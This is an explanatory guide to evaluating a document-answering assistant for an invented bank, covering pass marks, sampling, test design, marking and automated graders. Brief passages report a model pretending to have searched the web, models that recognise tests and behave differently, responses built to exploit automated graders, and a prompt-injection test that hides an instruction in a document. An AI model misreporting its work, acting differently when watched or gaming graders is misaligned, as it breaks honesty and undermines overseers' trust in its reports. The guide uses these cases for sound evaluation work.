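|---|---|---|
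| Factual errors and omissions | Compare answers with facts that experts have listed, and check which documents the search found | Ask for the overseas payment fee and look for both the £25 charge and the premium waiver |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Make requests that the system should refuse or redirect | Ask whether to lift a particular customer's fraud hold |
| Privacy and security | Plant fictitious personal details and try to extract them | Put an invented account number in a test document and ask for it |
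| Bias and unfairness | Ask pairs of questions that differ in one personal characteristic | Ask the same lending question about customers of two nationalities |
| Instability under change | Repeat a fixed set of tests after every significant change | Repeat the fee questions when a new schedule arrives |
| Adversarial use and misuse | Search for successful attacks and turn them into repeatable tests | Hide an instruction in a document and see whether the assistant obeys it |

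Zhou also links each category to the part of the system most likely to be responsible. For example, filters and policy checks are the main defence against out-of-scope advice, while prompts and document search often cause factual errors. One of Zhou's examples of a factual failure is an assistant that mixes old and current workflows, much like the assistant quoting last year's fee.

The categories fit the four questions imperfectly. Model error and hallucination both fall under factual errors, and wrongful use spans several categories. Neither explainability nor unwarranted trust has its own category, although Zhou suggests user studies and limited pilots for systems that influence clinical work. An evaluator who relied on the table alone might never find out whether clerks check the assistant's answers. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations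 and that it prescribes no metrics or thresholds, so the bank has to set its own.

### A severity scale

Before choosing metrics, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* advises, an institution should define what counts as correct, acceptable, incomplete or unsafe, and what needs escalation. A severity scale does part of this job by sorting failures according to their consequences. The invented bank uses four levels:

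| Level | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial | The clerk's decision and advice stay the same | The assistant gives the right fee and waiver but slightly misstates the schedule's title |
| 2. Minor | The bank can correct the result cheaply | It quotes £20 for a £25 payment |
| 3. Serious | A customer suffers a loss or distress that is hard to put right | It promises up to £5,000 for a funeral within 48 hours, and the family signs a contract relying on the money |
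| 4. Critical | The bank breaks the law or causes a severe, irreversible loss | It wrongly states that a sanctions hold no longer applies, and the clerk releases the payment |

Errors at levels 2 to 4 are material. Nobody acts on the answers during a test, so the evaluator rates the worst consequence that could plausibly follow from each one. The examples help different graders apply the same standard.

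### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark starts with the amount of harm the bank could tolerate. In the simplest calculation,

*maximum error rate* = *tolerable number of material errors* / *expected number of answers*

Suppose the invented bank decides it can cope with at most 3,000 material errors a month, most of them minor. With 50,000 questions a month, that gives a limit of 6%. Whether this limit is sensible depends partly on how well staff manage without the assistant. A 6% error rate would improve the service if clerks now misread policy in 10% of cases, but worsen it if they do so in 2%.

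The evaluator can test only a sample, and a lucky sample makes a system look better than it is. The bank therefore applies the 6% limit to the upper end of the 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true error rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. If 4 of 100 answers contain material errors, the observed rate is 4% but the upper end is almost 10%, so the system fails. With 40 errors in 1,000 answers, the observed rate is the same but the upper end is about 5.4%, so the system passes. A project team therefore cannot improve its chances by keeping the test small.

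The bank's second pass mark is an observed material error rate of no more than 8% on each topic. Without it, an assistant that failed every question on sanctions and fraud holds, but no others, could pass if the test were large enough. The overall limit is still necessary because, if all five topics had error rates of exactly 8%, staff would receive 4,000 materially wrong answers a month, above the tolerable 3,000.

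The topic limit applies to the observed error rate because the interval for a small sample would be so wide that even a topic the system handles well could fail. This makes the result depend more on chance. With 50 questions on a topic, the limit allows four errors, and a topic with a true error rate of 12% would still pass about 27% of the time.

Under both pass marks, a misquoted fee also counts the same as a wrongly released sanctions payment: one error. At the 8% limit, staff would receive 200 materially wrong answers a month on sanctions and fraud holds, which could be intolerable if many were critical. The evaluator therefore needs to report how severe the errors are as well as how often they occur. A stricter bank could set a separate limit on critical errors, but the invented bank leaves that judgement to the people who decide on deployment.

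The bank must set these limits before it sees any results. If it has set none and the upper end of the interval is 7%, the project team might say that 7% is close enough, that some questions were unfair or that several errors hardly mattered. The team might believe these arguments, but would probably not have raised them if the result had been 3%. If the scoping document already sets a limit of 6%, the team can still request an exception, but someone has to grant it openly. The bank should fix the severity scale and grading rules at the same time, because moving a few errors from level 2 to level 1 can make a failing system pass as effectively as raising the limit.

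The bank also needs to decide before testing what will happen if the system fails a test. Zhou recommends rules that link results to actions, such as blocking a release or requiring further review, and warns that without them even well-designed tests may not affect practice. In *Recursive Governance*, the head of the business line proposes each impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The same arrangement would suit pass marks, since the business line knows the consequences of errors but also wants the product to launch.

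## Choosing the test cases

A test case is one input together with a rule for judging the output. For the invented policy assistant, a case might be the question "How much to send money abroad?" with the rule that a correct answer includes the £25 charge and the waiver for premium accounts.

The evaluator needs two sets of cases. A representative sample resembles the questions staff will ask, so its error rate estimates the error rate in use. A targeted set contains questions the evaluator chose because the system might fail on them. It can reveal failures a representative sample would miss, but its error rate depends on how hard the questions are.

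### Why the two sets must stay separate

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for both difficult prompts and ordinary use. On prompts built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke the company's rules on harassment. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of responses in ordinary use would potentially break them. Treating the first figure as the rate in ordinary use would overstate the problem by a factor of about 300. OpenAI still reports the two kinds of test separately for a later model, GPT-5.6.

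The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system has no serious faults because none appeared in a representative sample. A fault that affected one question in 1,000 would give the bank's staff 50 wrong answers a month, yet a random sample of 600 questions would include no affected questions about 55% of the time.

Targeted sets can also mislead about whether a new version is better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Where they could compare the two methods, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were close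 to chance at 54%.

The replayed conversations were less useful for predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. In one misbehaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and the predicted rate was a twenty-first of the eventual one. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments, which is another reason to test the bank's assistant with its real settings and document store.

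*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found that prompts in public attack sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, but the paper reports no known large public collection of real attacks against which to check this.

The evaluator should therefore label every case with its set and never pool the results. Adding 100 hard questions to the representative sample would raise the assistant's measured error rate even though the assistant had not changed.

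### Finding representative questions

Before launch, the evaluator needs test questions similar to those staff will ask. The best source is usually a pilot, in which a few branches use the assistant. The evaluator can keep the clerks' questions, discard the old answers and put the questions to the frozen version. But pilot users may be volunteers who like new tools, and a short pilot may miss seasonal questions. Questions also change over time. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have predicted better.

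Without a pilot, the bank could use intranet searches or calls to its staff helpline. Williams and colleagues tested a comparable substitute, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so an imperfect source can still be informative.

Models are also less likely to recognise real questions as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so the evaluator should keep the clerks' fragments and abbreviations.

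Staff can also write down questions they recently needed answered. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for a university's document assistant, collecting 322 questions from 89 students. They compared these with 1,851 synthetic questions, which a Google tool had generated from the university's documents:

| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
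| Documents needed to answer them | 165 | 53 |
| Share that relied on the three most-used documents | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share that no single document could answer | 0% | 49% |
| Search put the right document in its top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The generated questions were long, well formed and spread across the documents, while students repeatedly asked about a few practical matters, sometimes in a single word such as "Timetable?". The number of questions did not explain the gap in search results, since the best search configuration scored at least 82% on each of 1,000 random sets of 165 synthetic questions.

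Even the score on students' questions needs careful interpretation, because a program that returned the five most-requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best real search. The study also covers only one assistant. Surveys have their own bias because people report the questions they remember, so clerks might recall a difficult bereavement case and forget the fee they looked up ten times that week.

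Synthetic questions can still help to compare some designs. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used about 100 human and 100 synthetic questions for each of four document collections. Search settings, such as the number of passages fetched, ranked in much the same order on the synthetic questions as on the human ones. The synthetic questions were unreliable for ranking language models and sometimes reversed the order found with human questions.

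Kucia and Gawlik also found a problem with search, where a method that added keyword matching did better on synthetic questions but was slower and no more accurate on students' questions. The two studies may disagree because they changed different parts of the search, but both found synthetic questions easier than real ones. An evaluator who used only synthetic questions would probably underestimate the assistant's error rate. Synthetic questions are more useful for checking that the assistant can find every policy document.

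### Dividing the questions among topics

A stratum is a part of the expected inputs that the evaluator samples and reports separately. The invented bank can use its five topics as strata. If a system has no natural categories, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest creating them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a clustering program can group them, and each group becomes a stratum.

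Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, describe a version for banks:

1. Compute an embedding for every document.
2. Shorten the embeddings, because clustering works poorly on very long lists of numbers.
3. Cluster the documents by topic.
4. Sample documents from each cluster.
5. Have a language model write questions about them.

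The drawback is that the clusters reflect the bank's documents rather than the questions staff ask. A long sanctions manual could fill a third of the document store but attract only 5% of the questions. The evaluator can give some clusters more weight, but someone has to know which topics staff ask about. Clustering questions from a pilot would address this problem.

Suppose the evaluator can ask 600 questions. Proportional allocation divides them according to each topic's share of expected use, and equal allocation gives every topic the same number. The table also shows the standard error in percentage points, which is roughly the typical gap between a measured error rate and the true one. The standard errors are based on the assumption that the assistant gets 5% of questions wrong on every topic.

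| Topic | Proportional | Standard error | Equal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 240 | 1.4 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Cards | 150 | 1.8 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Lending | 120 | 2.0 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Bereavement and powers of attorney | 60 | 2.8 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Sanctions and fraud holds | 30 | 4.0 | 120 | 2.0 |
| All topics | 600 | 0.9 | 600 | 1.0 |

For a single topic, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true error rate and *n* the number of questions.

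Proportional allocation gives a slightly more precise overall rate. It also improves on a simple random sample, which could easily contain as few as 20 or as many as 40 questions on sanctions and fraud holds. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites the textbook result that stratifying in proportion to size gives a more precise estimate than simple random sampling.

Equal allocation gives much better information about rare topics. With 30 questions on sanctions and fraud holds, the bank's 8% limit allows two errors, and an assistant with a true error rate of 12% would pass about 28% of the time. With 120 questions, the limit allows nine errors, and the same assistant would pass about 8% of the time. Equal allocation suits the bank better because it has set a limit for every topic.

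Dividing the questions equally among topics makes the overall rate less precise, so that 600 questions estimate it about as well as 436 divided in proportion to use. The evaluator must also weight each topic by its share of use when calculating that rate. Finding the questions may be harder, because the bank would need about 2,400 pilot questions to obtain 120 on sanctions and fraud holds.

Neyman allocation puts more questions where the results vary most. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this rule and the proportional one from the same problem, which is to divide a fixed number of cases so that the sum of *a*/*n* over all strata is as small as possible. Here *n* is the number of cases in a stratum and *a* is the weight it carries in the calculation. The solution makes *n* proportional to √*a*. If *a* is the square of the stratum's share of use, the result is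 proportional allocation, which needs no knowledge of the error rates. Multiplying *a* by the variance within the stratum gives Neyman allocation:

*n* ∝ *share of use* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

If the assistant got 20% of questions wrong on sanctions and fraud holds and 2% on everything else, that topic would receive about 78 of the 600 questions. The evaluator doesn't know the error rates before the test but could estimate them from an early batch. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) warns that small batches give unstable estimates and that the rule can allocate nothing to a stratum, and suggests setting a minimum for each one.

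Stratified sampling may not improve the estimate enough to justify the extra work. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation both reduced the estimate's mean squared error to about 91% of its level under uniform random sampling. An approximate Neyman rule reduced it to about 84%.

### Building the targeted set

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020) developed CheckList, a systematic method for thinking of difficult cases, because a high score on ordinary test data can hide basic faults. One model in their study scored 92.7% on a standard test of whether a text is positive or negative, but failed 84.8% of simple cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

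The evaluator draws a grid with a row for each capability the system needs, such as understanding negation or the order of events. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple question with a known answer. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test changes something that should affect it in a predictable way. One row for the policy assistant might look like this:

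| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying exceptions to fees | Ask what it costs to send money abroad from a branch. Expect £25 and the premium waiver. | Misspell "abroad" as "abraod". Expect the same fee and waiver. | Add that the customer has a premium account. Expect no charge. |

CheckList originally tested models that choose a label or pick out a short answer, whose outputs are easy to compare. The assistant's wording may vary even when its meaning doesn't, so an invariance test has to compare meaning. The evaluator should also repeat the original question several times. Otherwise, it might attribute a chance difference to the misspelling.

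The grid seems to help people find faults. In one user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. In another, the team responsible for a commercial product found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. But people still have to think of the capabilities and write the templates, which takes time and knowledge of the subject.

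Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, automated much of that work. The researchers, mostly from Wells Fargo's model risk team, used Amazon customer reviews. They grouped the reviews into five clusters and took ten representative reviews from each. To avoid choosing "Five stars!" several times, they scored each candidate as

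(1 − *λ*) × *similarity to the topic* − *λ* × *greatest similarity to a review already chosen*

with *λ* set to 0.5. A language model then turned each review into about four one-sentence tests, giving roughly 200 tests per run.

The tests could not simply inherit the label of the original review. A negative review that praised a toy's quality but criticised its price could produce a positive sentence about quality. The researchers therefore had a language model label every test, checked the labels by hand and removed the ambiguous cases. They ran the process three times and combined the results:

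| Model | Accuracy on original test reviews | On generated tests | On generated tests and rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| LightGBM | 91.7% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| DistilBERT | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| BERT | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Logistic regression and LightGBM, which worked from word counts, did much worse on sentences that were meant to be easy. Accuracy barely changed for BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. On the original reviews, only about four percentage points separated the best model from the worst. The gap grew to almost 16 points on the generated tests and to 21 on the rewordings.

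The experiment involved only models that sort reviews as positive or negative. For the policy assistant, the evaluator could cluster staff questions and have a language model write short variants, but an expert would still need to supply the correct answers. The evaluator should also keep ambiguous cases, because staff will ask ambiguous questions.

*RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) adapted automatic test generation to systems that answer from documents. Its program generates questions about the passages that are hardest to read, information missing from the documents, and sections that no other question has covered. Across 24 combinations of language model and search model, it recorded 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs (30%). The program deliberately chose difficult questions, so this rate is not an estimate of how often such systems get ordinary questions wrong.

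A simpler generator without these strategies found 20,293 failures in the same number of runs. The program with the strategies found about a quarter more failures in the commercial models but slightly fewer in the open-weight ones, mainly because one of those was so weak that almost any questions made it fail. An automated grader decided what counted as a failure, and the researchers used four larger models, not people, to check a sample of its decisions. The comparison is therefore only modest evidence that the extra strategies help.

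Their unanswerable questions are still worth copying. In one example, a system correctly named the functions of the respiratory system even though its documents did not cover the subject. The program counted this as a failure because the system should have said it lacked the information. Answering from outside the documents would be risky in a bank, where the assistant might fill a gap in the policies with another bank's rule. Requests outside the assistant's approved purpose need separate tests for wrongful use.

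To test how the assistant handles outdated documents, the evaluator can put both fee schedules in a copy of the document store and ask for the overseas payment fee. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest changing the order of the retrieved passages. If the answer changes from £25 to £20 when last year's schedule comes first, the assistant is relying on position instead of date. If two current policies contradict each other, the assistant should point out the conflict rather than silently choose one.

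Long inputs matter because a model can accept only a limited amount of text, and the system may cut off the rest. A clerk might paste in several pages of policy and ask a question at the end. The evaluator can put the sentence the answer depends on at the beginning, then the middle, then the end of the pasted text, and compare the answers.

Misspellings and other languages can affect the search as well as the model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, swapping two neighbouring letters changed the result in about 4% to 18% of cases, depending on the model and task. Current models may be less sensitive to typos, but a keyword search can still miss a misspelt country name in a sanctions question. If staff may write in Welsh, someone who reads both languages should compare the Welsh answers with the English ones.

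### Combining conditions

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. For example, the assistant might choose the right fee schedule in English but the old one in Welsh. Suppose the evaluator wants to vary four conditions, each with three possible values. Testing every combination would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 questions. Pairwise testing covers every pair of values with only nine:

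| Test | Documents | Length | Spelling | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current version only | One line | Correct | English |
| 2 | Current version only | Paragraph | Typing errors | Welsh |
| 3 | Current version only | Several pages | Abbreviations | Mixed |
| 4 | Old version also present | One line | Typing errors | Mixed |
| 5 | Old version also present | Paragraph | Abbreviations | English |
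| 6 | Old version also present | Several pages | Correct | Welsh |
| 7 | No answer in documents | One line | Abbreviations | Welsh |
| 8 | No answer in documents | Paragraph | Correct | Mixed |
| 9 | No answer in documents | Several pages | Typing errors | English |

Test 6 combines the old schedule with Welsh, and every other pair also appears exactly once. Repeating the design for all five topics takes 45 questions instead of 405. CheckList's templates generate every combination, which is practical when a program can mark the answers but expensive when an expert has to read each one.

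Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Any three of these conditions have 27 combinations of values, and the nine tests cover only nine of them. When a test fails, the evaluator also has to change one condition at a time to find the cause. If test 6 fails, the cause could be the old schedule, the long input, the Welsh or some combination of them.

### Keeping the test questions secret

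Using the same test questions to choose a design and to report its score inflates that score, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose developers try 20 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true error rate of 5%. If the errors occur independently, there is about a 53% chance that at least one prompt will make no more than one error. The developers would choose that prompt and report an error rate of 1% or less, although its true rate is still 5%.

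The evaluator therefore needs test questions that the developers have never seen. The evaluator should remove close rewordings of the developers' own questions, since a system tuned on "What is the overseas payment fee?" has an advantage on "How much to send money abroad?" It should also store the questions where the developers cannot open them and record who has access.

Testing a vendor's model sends the questions outside the bank, so the contract should bar the vendor from training on them. The correct answers and grading rules can stay with the evaluator.

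Even a secret set goes out of date as policies and staff questions change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends sampling live traffic and replacing test sets regularly. It attributes 10% of the incidents it classified to evaluation failures, a category that includes contaminated test sets and test questions that do not match real use. The true share may be higher, because these failures trigger no alarm. A set can also become too easy. OpenAI introduced its difficult prompts after its models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older set.

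Developers usually need to see some failed cases to repair the system. Those cases can then become regression tests, but they no longer belong in the secret set. Replacing only the failed cases would make the next test too easy, because the assistant would already have answered most of the remaining questions correctly. To measure the error rate after a repair, the evaluator needs a fresh sample for every topic.

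## Measuring model error

The basic measure of error is the share of answers that contain a material error. To calculate it, the evaluator has to define what counts as an error, mark the answers consistently and weight the results to reflect normal use. If a program does some of the marking, the evaluator also has to correct for the program's mistakes.

### What counts as an error

The definition of model error depends on the task. For summaries, Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate completeness (whether the summary captures all the key points) from accuracy (whether it misrepresents facts). A summary of a customer's complaint could be accurate but leave out the customer's request for a refund. To measure completeness, an expert can list the key points before seeing the summary. A summary that includes four of five points is 80% complete. If one of its ten statements is false, it is 90%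 accurate.

For RAG systems, they use three measures:

| Measure | What it asks | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the fetched passages support the answer's statements? | The assistant promises funeral money that no passage mentions |
| Answer relevance | Does the answer cover the question without padding? | A clerk asks about payments abroad and gets the fee for domestic payments |
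| Context relevance | Do the passages contain enough information, and little else? | The search fetches mortgage rules for a question about personal loans |

Programs can estimate all three. Sudjianto and colleagues compute an embedding for every sentence and compare pairs of sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Their simplest score for faithfulness, which they call groundedness, is

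*groundedness* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*

where *k* is the number of sentences in the answer and each *s* is the similarity between one of those sentences and the closest sentence in the passages. The sentence with the lowest *s* is the first one to check. Context relevance and answer relevance work the same way, with the question in place of the answer or the passages.

These scores take little computation and are easy to inspect, but an average can hide a serious fault. If nine sentences score 0.9 and an invented one scores 0.3, the answer still averages 0.84. The scores can also miss contradictions. "The fee is £20" and "The fee is £25" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The researchers also describe a method that tests whether the passages logically imply the answer, which is closer to the claim-level checks used for hallucination.

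The £20 answer could score well on all three measures, so calculating the error rate requires a fourth, correctness, which compares the answer with current policy. The other three help to find the cause of a wrong answer.

### Retrieval failures and generation failures

A wrong answer from a RAG system can come from the documents, the search or the language model. The evaluator can usually tell which by checking the record of fetched passages:

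| Is the right passage in the store? | Did the search fetch it? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| No | It could not | Document store |
| Yes | No | Search (a retrieval failure) |
| Yes | Yes | Language model or prompt (a generation failure) |

The £20 answer is a retrieval failure if the search fetched only last year's schedule, and a generation failure if the search fetched both schedules and the model used the old one. Removing the old schedule would fix either failure, but a better search would fix only the retrieval failure.

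*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) reported results for search and answering separately for three OpenAI models. On financial questions with five fetched passages, average faithfulness ranged from 0.39 for GPT-5.2 to 0.78 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Fetching ten passages instead of three let the search find a relevant document for 64% of questions, up from 53%, but more than doubled the cost.

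Better search results did not always produce more faithful answers. In a test on 80 scientific claims, reordering the results of a keyword search lowered the search's success rate from 85% to 81%, but faithfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.53. The drop in search success is only three claims, so it could be chance. The faithfulness scores came from an automated grader and varied a lot between runs with the same model and settings. One run of 60 claims scored 0.58 and another 0.72.

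### Marking by people

Markers need written rules that cover the answers they are likely to see. For the question "How much to send money abroad?", the invented bank's rule might be:

| Answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| £25, waived for premium accounts | Correct |
| The same, but with a small mistake in the schedule's title | Trivial error, not material |
| £25, with no mention of the waiver | Minor error, material because the clerk could charge a premium customer |
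| £20 | Minor error, material |
| "I cannot find this fee" | Unanswered, counted separately |

An assistant could achieve a low error rate by declining every hard question, so the evaluator should report the share of unanswered questions next to the error rate.

Two raters should mark each answer without seeing each other's marks, and a third should settle disagreements. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) followed this procedure when it checked automated preferences between pairs of responses. For numerical scores, it averaged the two raters' scores when they differed by less than two points and sent larger differences to the third rater.

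Suppose two markers at the invented bank mark all 600 answers. Both find a material error in 32 answers, and neither finds one in 548. The first marker alone finds an error in 12, and the second alone in 8. They agree on 580 answers, or 96.7%, but much of this agreement could be due to chance. Both markers report few errors, so they would agree on most answers even if each chose at random which answers to mark as wrong.

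Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. The first marker reports errors in 44 answers (7.3%) and the second in 40 (6.7%). By chance, both would report an error in 0.5% of answers and neither would in 86.5%, so *pₑ* is about 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.9667 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.74. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

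No single value of kappa is good enough for every purpose, and the 20 disagreements can be more informative than kappa itself. If most of them involve omitted exceptions, the rule on omissions is probably unclear. In the example, the third marker finds a material error in 9 of the 20, which brings the total to 41.

Weighted kappa penalises confusing level 1 with level 4 on a severity scale more than confusing level 1 with level 2. *ProactBench* (2026), which compares an automated grader with people on a three-level scale, specified both plain and weighted kappa before analysing the results, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever statistic looks best.

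Careful markers can still disagree. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses data in which nine people judged whether responses about state institutions favoured one country. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two markers, was only 0.38. Agreement should be much better on questions about fees because the fee schedule gives the answers.

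### The error rate in normal use

With 120 questions on each topic, the invented assistant's results are:

| Topic | Share of use | Material errors | Error rate | Expected errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 40% | 2 | 1.7% | 333 |
| Cards | 25% | 3 | 2.5% | 313 |
| Lending | 20% | 6 | 5.0% | 500 |
| Bereavement and powers of attorney | 10% | 12 | 10.0% | 500 |
| Sanctions and fraud holds | 5% | 18 | 15.0% | 375 |
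| All topics | 100% | 41 | 4.0% (weighted) | 2,021 |

Dividing 41 errors by 600 answers gives 6.8%, but that pooled rate overstates the error rate in use. Sanctions and fraud holds account for a fifth of the test questions and only a twentieth of the questions staff ask. The evaluator should weight each topic's error rate *p* by its share of use *W*:

*weighted rate* = Σ *W* × *p*

= 0.40 × 1.7% + 0.25 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.05 × 15% = 4.0%

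The standard error combines the uncertainty from the five topics, where *n* is the number of questions on each:

*standard error* = √(Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.78 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2.5% to 5.6%. The upper end is below the bank's overall limit of 6%, so the assistant meets the first pass mark. It fails the second because the error rates on bereavement and sanctions each exceed the 8% limit for a single topic.

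The formula is an approximation and is less reliable when errors are few. For fees alone, it gives an interval from −0.6% to 4.0%, although an error rate cannot be negative. An exact method gives 0.2% to 5.9%. Combining Wilson intervals, which handle small counts better, puts the upper end of the interval for the weighted rate at about 6.5%, which would turn the pass into a fail. The bank therefore needs to name the formula when it sets the pass mark. The invented bank chose the simple formula, but the evaluator should report that the pass depends on that choice.

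When a test finds no failures at all, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, which is plainly wrong. The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*upper limit* = 3 / *n*

If a model has no failures in 300 randomly chosen cases, its failure rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 50,000 questions a month, that would be 500 failures. If it has no failures on 120 sanctions questions, its failure rate on that topic could still be 2.5%, or about 62 failures a month.

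In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on these statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The bank needs generalized accuracy because the 600 questions represent thousands that staff will ask. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because another sample of questions might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show which would do better on similar questions.

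Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how capable each AI model is and how difficult each question is. These can produce narrower intervals but require more assumptions. The bank has one system and one answer to each question, so the simpler weighted formula is probably enough.

NIST's other 2026 documents are broader. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks, with comments due by 31 March. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes the interpretation of results, so it does not give evaluators a pass mark.

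### Automated graders and their errors

If marking one answer takes four minutes, having two people mark each of 600 answers takes 80 hours. A language model can grade them in minutes, but it also makes errors. Such graders tend to give higher marks to longer answers, to whichever answer comes first in a comparison, and to text from the same or a related model. Sudjianto and colleagues warn that a grader may share misconceptions with the model it assesses. RAND, a research organisation, reports that these graders show bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical subjects.

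The evaluator can easily test for some of these biases by swapping the order of two answers, adding harmless padding to one, or using a grader from a different vendor. Deliberate exploitation is harder to rule out. Messing cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which responses optimised to exploit an automated grader won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark.

Messing measured how much the choice of grader matters by having three language models judge whether 141 responses to risky prompts were safe. Messing varied the grading prompt and the temperature and repeated each combination eight times, for 50,760 judgements in all. The graders found 94% of responses safe overall but disagreed about which were unsafe. Those disagreements accounted for 44% of the total variance, compared with 4% for the wording of the grading prompt. Adding a second or third grader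 would therefore have helped much more than rewriting the prompt.

Grading more answers does not correct a mistake the grader makes every time, but it still narrows an ordinary confidence interval. Intervals that should have included the true value 95% of the time did so only 80% of the time in Messing's safety data and 49% of the time in a test that rated political ideology on a scale.

Graders can agree and still be wrong, so Messing compared them with the nine people who judged the responses about state institutions. Single combinations of grader, prompt and temperature matched the human majority on 66% to 84% of the 50 responses. Averaging over graders and temperatures gave 80% agreement, a higher rate than 73% of the single combinations achieved. The task was subjective, so these figures may understate how well graders would do on bank fees. The graders' marks varied most on the responses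 they tended to get wrong, which suggests that people should review answers whose marks vary widely.

*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) found closer agreement between a small language model and an expert, who rescored 50 responses that the model had graded for hallucination. Their scores were within 10 points of each other for 45 responses. But the model scored 41 responses at 80 or higher, and the expert scored only 35 of those that high. With one expert and 50 responses, the study provides little evidence about rare mistakes.

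Before relying on a grader, the evaluator should compare its scores with people's judgments on a random sample of the system's answers. Sudjianto and colleagues propose doing this in two stages. The first fits a curve, such as a logistic regression, that converts the grader's score into the probability that a person would judge the answer sound. For example, a raw score of 0.7 might correspond to a 90% probability.

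The second stage, conformal prediction, decides which answers a person should check. It uses a separate set of human-marked answers:

1. For each answer, calculate 1 minus the probability that the curve gave to the mark the person chose.
2. Sort these values. For 90% confidence with 99 answers, take the 90th smallest and call it *q*.
3. For a new answer, keep every mark whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

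Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the method keeps any mark with a probability of at least 30%. If a new answer has a 90% chance of being sound, only "sound" remains and the program can accept it. If the chance is 50%, both marks remain and a person decides. A person also decides if neither mark remains, which can happen when *q* is below 0.5.

The 90% is an average over all answers, which is a weakness when errors are rare. If 4% of answers contain errors, a program that marked everything "sound" would be right 96% of the time without catching any errors. The evaluator should therefore also check the confidence level on answers that people marked as wrong.

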